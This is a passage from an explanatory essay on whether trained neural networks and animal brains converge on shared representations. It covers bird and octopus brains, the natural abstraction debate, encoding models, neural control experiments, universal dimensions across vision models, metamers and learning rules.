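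Many of the best-known feats are less informative. Quanta Magazine mentions that octopuses have escaped from tanks, unscrewed jars and carried shells as shields. These observations show flexible behaviour, but without controlled tests we can't tell whether the animal planned, learned by trial and error or relied on an instinct to explore.

### What animals can show about trained networks

Whether these brains count as one solution or several depends on the level of comparison:

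| Level | Birds and mammals | Octopuses and vertebrates |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Both can match numbers, but the crows tested were less precise than monkeys | Both learn from experience, with few tests designed for direct comparison |
| Code | Similar number neurons in crows and monkeys | Too few recordings to compare |
| Circuit | Similar stations and columns, mostly different excitatory neurons | Some shared wiring plans, with different details |
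| Architecture | Clusters in birds, layers in mammals | Most octopus neurons are in the arms |

The differences between bird and octopus brains do not refute the idea that networks trained on one task converge. Claims such as the contravariance principle concern systems that solve the same task, and birds and octopuses do so only in part. They have different bodies, senses and goals. An octopus has to coordinate eight flexible arms, while a bird needs a brain light enough for flight. Natural selection also favours reproductive success rather than accuracy on a common test.

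The similarities are also weaker evidence for a single solution than they appear, because all these animals inherited many of the same components. They also live with the same physics, so objects persist and larger quantities are harder to tell apart. In the same article, Tosches suggests that vertebrates have limited freedom in how they can build an intelligent brain, but that invertebrates can do it in much stranger ways. If she is right, crows and monkeys may match more because both have vertebrate brains than because intelligence requires it.

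Networks also have a kind of shared ancestry in their common designs and overlapping training data, so agreement between two transformers trained on internet text is more like agreement between two species of crow than between a crow and an octopus.

The bird example shows that a difference in parts does not rule out a shared algorithm. "You can build the same circuits from different cell types," Bastienne Zaremba told Quanta Magazine. Similar responses are not enough to establish a shared algorithm, since untrained networks can also have number-selective units.

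### Convergent and natural abstractions

Two hypotheses from online discussions of AI differ on how far this kind of agreement should extend. In this debate, an abstraction is a short summary of a complicated system that keeps what is useful for prediction. For example, a box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure.

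According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the physical world is full of such summaries. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* divides the hypothesis into two claims: the information about a system that matters far from it is usually much simpler than the system itself, and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same summaries. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critical post, credits the hypothesis to the researcher John Wentworth.

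*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, proposes a weaker claim based on convergent evolution. Different systems often arrive at the same abstractions if they face similar pressures and learn in similar environments, but they may stop agreeing when those conditions change. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes partly because both have a spine. Squid also hunt in the sea, but have no spine and look quite different.

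The two hypotheses share many predictions. The post predicts that aliens would discover arithmetic and geometry and think in terms of objects, because those ideas compress information about any world with our physics. They would have concepts such as apples, chairs or money only if they studied Earth or learned from human data. Agreement among networks trained on human data therefore does little to distinguish between the hypotheses. *An Ontology of Representations* makes the related argument that current AI systems are converging on the world at a human scale, as seen through human instruments and theories.

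One defender of natural abstractions replied to the post that the relevant pressures are close to universal. Every mind has to predict well with limited time and memory, so even minds with different senses should share many abstractions. On this view, the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting if it required further shared pressures. The dispute is partly about whether the need for prediction and efficiency is enough to produce shared abstractions.

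The post's main example is image classifiers. An ordinary classifier gives most photographs of apples the same label people do, but a change too small for a person to notice can make it label an apple a toaster with high confidence. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. For instance, a change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the cloud's white areas as snow.

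The post treats this as evidence that human-like visual concepts depend on a particular constraint, here consistency across resolutions. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that the constraint removed a flaw and let the classifiers find concepts that already existed. Both readings fit the result, but the weaker hypothesis needs fewer assumptions. The stronger one requires agreement between systems that share little beyond the need to predict and to use resources sparingly. Octopuses come closer to meeting that condition than crows do, but researchers have barely begun to record from octopus brains.

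## How closely trained networks match brains

Some trained networks have units that respond to number much as neurons in crows and monkeys do. Neuroscientists have made far larger comparisons for vision and language, where they can give a network and a brain the same photographs or sentences. They record from monkeys with electrodes and from people mostly with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen. Each fMRI measurement covers a voxel, a small cube of tissue with many thousands of neurons.

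### Predicting neurons from network activity

Researchers usually compare networks with brains using an encoding model. They show the same images to a network and an animal, then use regression to find the weighted sum of the network's activity that best predicts each neuron's or voxel's response. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to images left out of the fitting. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues reviewed 25 fMRI studies of language models, and 22 used encoding models. The main alternative, representational similarity analysis, fits no weights. It measures how much the responses to each pair of items differ in the network and in the brain, then correlates the two sets of differences.

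Daniel Yamins and colleagues popularised encoding models in 2014. They found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the responses of neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Nobody had trained the networks on brain data, yet the best one explained about half of the variance in those responses. This suggested that learning to recognise objects had pushed the network towards the brain's solution.

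Scores have since bunched together. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, cite surveys in which hundreds of networks, with very different designs and training objectives, predict high-level visual cortex to within 0.1 of each other in correlation. One reason is that regression is flexible. Suppose a neuron responds only to faces, and two networks represent four pictures as follows:

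| Picture | Network A | Network B | Neuron's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face by day | (10, 1) | (1, 10) | 20 |
| Face at night | (10, 0) | (1, 0) | 20 |
| House by day | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | 0 |
| House at night | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Regression multiplies the first coordinate by 2 for network A and by 20 for network B, and predicts the neuron perfectly from either. But network A puts the two faces close together, while network B puts the daytime face next to the daytime house. A similarity analysis would detect this difference. Real encoding models usually penalise large weights, which would put network B at a slight disadvantage, but they also fit hundreds of weights per neuron.

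*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports that an overly flexible comparison can favour the wrong model of human judgements, even with a massive behavioural dataset. The choice of pictures also matters, because neither regression nor similarity analysis can distinguish a fur detector from a dog detector if dogs are the only furry things in the set.

### Controlling neurons instead of predicting them

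Prince and colleagues looked for hidden differences between networks by using them to design new images. They compared an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-50, with a version trained to resist adversarial changes, small alterations that fool a network. Both predicted the firing of neurons in a macaque's face-selective regions about equally well. They then altered ten photographs in 11 steps each, so that a given network predicted a steady rise in a neuron's firing, and showed the monkey the altered images the next day.

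The correlation between planned and actual firing averaged 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the ordinary one. In a second monkey the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network's images emphasised the outlines of faces, while the ordinary network's relied more on textures such as hair and fur. Each comparison covered only five recording sites, but the robust network scored higher in both monkeys. In October 2026 the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* described a similar split among leading models.

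Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how a model can predict a neuron's responses well but be poor at controlling them. Natural images vary much more in their broad shapes than in their finest detail, so regression can badly misjudge the effect of fine detail without losing much accuracy. Suppose a neuron's response equals a shape feature s, which has a standard deviation of 1, but the regression learns s + 5d, where d is a detail feature with a standard deviation of 0.01. The error is 0.25 percent of the response's variance. To drive the neuron, the researcher changes the image in the direction of the weights, (1, 5), which mostly alters the detail. A step of length 1 raises the predicted response by 5.1 but the real one by 0.2.

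Researchers can also build images on which networks disagree and see which network is right. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes an ambiguous digit that one model reads as a 3 and another as a 7. Ordinary digits don't distinguish the models, because people and models all read them correctly.

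### What 162 vision models share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a representation recur across networks. They showed 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object to 162 models. For each model, they used the last layer before the output to calculate the similarity between every pair of photographs. They then gave each photograph i a list wᵢ of 50 nonnegative values, so that the inner product wᵢ·wⱼ came as close as possible to the similarity of photographs i and j. Each position in the list is a dimension. One might be high for animals and another for red objects.

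The researchers paired each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average match with its partners, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match in every model. The highest score was 0.54, about 64 percent of the practical maximum of 0.84, which is how closely repeated runs on a single model typically matched.

Human raters looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension. They judged that 80 percent of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by meaning, alone or together with appearance, but they could make no sense of 78 percent of the least universal ones. The universal dimensions were no more important to a model's overall similarity structure than its idiosyncratic ones, so models share a meaningful part of their representations but differ on much of the rest.

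A model's average universality was almost uncorrelated with its accuracy (−0.04) and number of parameters (0.08). This fits poorly with Huh and colleagues' claim that better models agree more. Universality did not differ significantly between convolutional networks and transformers trained on the same photographs, or between models trained on a standard image collection and models trained on a much larger version of it.

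Mahner and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single design choice explains universality, though several of their comparisons involved only nine or ten models, too few to rule out even large effects. Narrow training did clearly matter. In a set of 25 networks with the same design and training images, each network was trained on one visual task. Average universality for groups of related tasks ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all models. Within this set, training to recognise objects gave the highest universality, and training to remove noise from images gave the lowest.

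Models with more universal dimensions better predicted the activity of macaque IT neurons (a correlation of 0.74 across models) and human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). Within models, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42 percent of the human choices, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing. The difference within models is small, but it is more convincing because the high correlations across models may partly reflect the narrowly trained networks, if those score low on every measure. Training nine models to imitate human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of them.

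Monkeys and people do not organise objects in exactly the same way. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) describes monkeys that could extend a rule such as animate versus inanimate to new pictures but failed with culturally defined categories. They behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people.

### A shared geometry across human brains

We can judge how similar a network is to a brain by comparing it with how similar two human brains are to each other. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, 2026) tested whether brains can be matched without using any picture that two people had both seen, much as vec2vec translates between text models without paired passages. The study used fMRI recordings of eight people, who each saw up to 10,000 photographs up to three times.

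They proceeded in three steps:

1. For each person, they trained an encoder to turn brain activity into a vector, so that repeated views of one photograph gave similar vectors and different photographs gave different ones.
2. For each pair of people, they grouped the vectors into clusters, matched the clusters by their distances from one another, and refined the match into a rotation.
3. They combined these rotations into one per person, which placed all eight people in a common space.

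The researchers tested the method on 515 photographs that everyone had seen and that were kept out of training. Given one person's vector for a photograph, they ranked another person's 515 vectors by closeness. The correct photograph came first 82 percent of the time, and its average rank was 2.11, compared with 258 by chance. Rotations fitted to pairs of people, using photographs both had seen, reached an average rank of 1.68, only slightly better than the method without pairs.

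Networks matched the brains less well, even though the researchers fitted those maps with matching photographs:

| Comparison | Average rank | Correct photograph first |
|---|---|---|
| Brain to brain, rotation without pairs | 2.11 | 82% |
| Best network to brain, rotation with pairs | 13.33 | 29% |
| Best network to brain, flexible linear map with pairs | 5.86 | 51% |

The better result with the flexible map suggests that networks hold much of the information in these brain vectors but arrange it differently. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because all eight brain encoders had the same design and training goal, and the networks did not. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right photograph does not prove that the distances match. People's brains are also not independent solutions, because people inherit the same brain plan.

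### Model size, training and data

If networks approach a representation that brains share, larger and better-trained networks should match brains more closely. For language models, the studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. Richard Antonello and colleagues found that predictions of brain activity improve with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size improves them by about the same amount. Two later studies also found that larger models match brains better.

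However, larger models also have more dimensions, which gives the regression more predictors. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width to isolate what training added. By that measure, the advantage of larger models disappeared or even reversed. Training still seems to matter in other studies. Antonello and Emily Cheng found that the match with brains grows during training, and Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva found that it does not come from next-word prediction alone.

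Training a language model on more than a modest amount of text may do little to improve its match to the brain. Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further gains in predicting text did not improve the match. This could mean that models reach the brain's representation early, or that fMRI is too coarse to detect what they learn later.

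Evidence on whether training on a wider variety of tasks makes networks match brains more closely is also divided. Khai Loong Aw and colleagues tested 25 models and found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as requests, improved brain alignment by an average of 6 percent. Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they compared models of equal size. López-Cardona and colleagues interpret the literature as supporting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but the studies that control for size and width are better tests of it and support it least.

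Predictions of brain activity can still improve when models take in more of the kinds of input that people do. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used models that process video, sound and text together, and ranked first in a contest to predict brain activity for material unlike the training data. Removing a small set of the models' features weakened the predictions, so a small part of what these models represent may account for much of their match to the brain.

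### Gaps between networks and the visual brain

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault regards agreement between capable networks and brains as the default, and their differences as the interesting part. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes four of these differences. One is that networks still explain only about half of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) neurons, roughly the same as ten years ago.

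Mineault sees no sign that scale will close this predictive gap. He cites a 2025 study by Drew Linsley and colleagues in which image classifiers above about 70 percent accuracy explained less of the neurons' activity and matched human judgements less well than less accurate ones. Also in 2025, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf found that the match with neurons levels off as training data grows, while the match with human behaviour keeps improving.

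A network can also predict neurons well while using features that those neurons don't track. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar reversed the usual test by predicting network units from neurons, and found this harder than predicting neurons from units. Suppose a network has one unit for shape and another for fine texture, while the recorded neurons respond only to shape. The network can then predict every neuron, but no combination of neurons can predict the texture unit, so the brain score would be perfect even though half of the network has no match in the recordings. Some of the missing dimensions may exist in unrecorded neurons. But networks trained to resist adversarial changes were easier to predict from neurons, which suggests that ordinary networks use fragile features that brains lack.

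This is compatible with the universal dimensions. Networks and brains can share a few dimensions that account for most of the variance, while networks also have many small dimensions of their own. These small dimensions barely affect similarity scores weighted by variance.

Mineault also argues that brains balance detail and robustness differently from networks. In mouse and macaque primary visual cortex (V1), the variance along the nth strongest direction of activity falls roughly as 1/n, so the tenth direction has about a tenth of the variance of the first. Carsen Stringer and colleagues argued in 2019 that if the variance fell more slowly, tiny changes in an image could alter the response abruptly, and that if it fell faster, the response would carry less detail.

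### Images that only the network finds identical

Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for neural networks by adjusting noise until a chosen layer responded to it almost as it did to a natural image or sound. The network treated the two as the same, but people often could not recognise metamers made from late layers. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so networks vary in which differences they ignore.

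In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) asked whether fitting networks to the same brain removes such differences. They used 80 networks from 15 families to predict eight people's fMRI responses in two visual areas by regression, which gave 1,280 encoding models. For each family, they made images that left its predicted brain response almost unchanged, and checked what the other families predicted.

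Ono and colleagues measured the change on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the average squared difference between two unrelated photographs. The change was 0.087 for the family that an image was made for and 0.413 for the others. The low score is unsurprising, since the researchers had optimised the images for that family. But although all the models had learned to predict the same recordings, they gave different predictions of which images a brain area would respond to in the same way. The experiment compared only predictions, so it does not show which family comes closest to the brain.

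### Whether the learning rule matters

Brains probably don't learn by the exact procedure that trains most networks. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its effect on the final error, and it is hard to see how a synapse could get that information. If other learning rules led to different representations, the difference would limit how closely trained networks could match brains.

*Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules* (Cao, Summerfield and Saxe, 2020) compares a continuous range of learning rules in a two-layer linear network. The network computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, where x identifies one of eight plants and animals, such as an oak or a canary, and ŷ is the network's prediction of 15 properties of that item. The inputs for different items have nothing in common, so any similarity between items in the hidden layer has to come from training.

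The output layer also sends feedback to the hidden layer, with strength γ. The main part of the rule compares the network's activity when it produces its own answer ŷ with its activity when someone fixes the output at the correct answer y. The weights change in proportion to:

W₁: W₂ᵀ(y − ŷ)xᵀ

W₂: (y − ŷ)xᵀW₁ᵀ + γ(yyᵀ − ŷŷᵀ)W₂

As γ approaches zero, this becomes gradient descent. A value of 1 gives contrastive Hebbian learning, which some neuroscientists consider more realistic, and −1 gives a version of predictive coding, where feedback cancels what the network already predicts. For any γ, every term is zero once ŷ equals y, so all these rules can stop at zero error. A second setting, η, adds Hebbian learning to the first layer, strengthening connections between units that are active together. Negative values weaken those connections instead.

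Most of the learning rules reached zero error but produced different hidden layers. With strongly negative feedback, the hidden layer emphasised the split between animals and plants, and with strongly positive feedback it emphasised fine distinctions such as oak versus pine. With strong Hebbian learning, it lost the hierarchy. Braun and colleagues show that in linear networks many different hidden layers can compute the same function, and here the learning rule determined which one the network learned.

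The differences also affected how the networks generalised. A network trained by gradient descent came to extend a new property of an oak to other items according to their place in the hierarchy. A network with γ = 1 and slightly negative η learned to represent siblings such as oak and pine as opposites, and its predictions did not follow the hierarchy.

Children usually learn broad categories before fine ones and go through phases of false belief, such as thinking that worms have bones. In linear networks that learned only eight items, gradient descent and a range of similar learning rules reproduced this pattern, while strong Hebbian learning did not. The pattern can therefore rule out some learning rules but is not enough to identify a single one.

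Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, suspect that in most known cases the rules by which synapses change have little influence on the algorithm a brain ends up with. They put more emphasis on the facts that neurons cannot fire at negative rates and that firing and large synapses use energy. They point out that penalising large weights in a linear network can leave only one solution for each function. Cao and colleagues did not penalise energy use, so the two views may be compatible. The learning rule could matter a lot when a network can use any solution, but much less when energy use is penalised. Training networks with the same range of rules and a penalty on energy use would test this.

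### From a matching representation to the brain's algorithm

Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton debated in November 2026 whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in models trained on vast amounts of brain data. A successful model would help researchers design experiments even if nobody understood it, but its predictions alone would not show what algorithm the brain uses.

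A good encoding score shows that a network and a brain area carry related information at one point, but not that they compute or use it in the same way. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, which requires a model to match the brain in both behaviour and internal representations. A model that meets this standard could still use a different algorithm from the brain, just as the two formula programs match in both respects but multiply 100 by 101 in different ways.

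Individual neurons can sometimes show which method a network uses when the overall geometry does not. Whittington and Dorrell describe a task with four points at the corners of a square, where diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. No straight line in the plane of the square separates the classes, but a third coordinate separates them by a distance Δ. When Δ is large, a trained network uses two hidden units to classify the points by that coordinate. When Δ is small, it uses four hidden units, one for each point. Both networks give the right answers, but their individual units show which method each uses.

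Grid cells and place cells in a rodent's brain look similar when researchers reduce their activity to a few dimensions, but the individual cells behave differently and probably serve different purposes. Similarity measures that ignore rotations discard these differences between individual cells. Whittington and Dorrell argue that energy costs and non-negative firing tend to align single neurons with separate variables, which makes their responses a better clue to the algorithm than in an arbitrary network.

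The best case for a shared algorithm comes from how animals track their heading by adding up their turns, a simpler task than recognising objects or understanding language. In a fly's brain, a bump of activity moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns, and the connections between the neurons keep the bump stable when the fly stops. Recurrent networks trained to track position from movement develop the same kind of mechanism, as Whittington and Dorrell note. For this task, researchers can compare both the states and how each state leads to the next. They cannot yet do this for vision, because they don't know which algorithm the brain uses or even exactly what task it solves.
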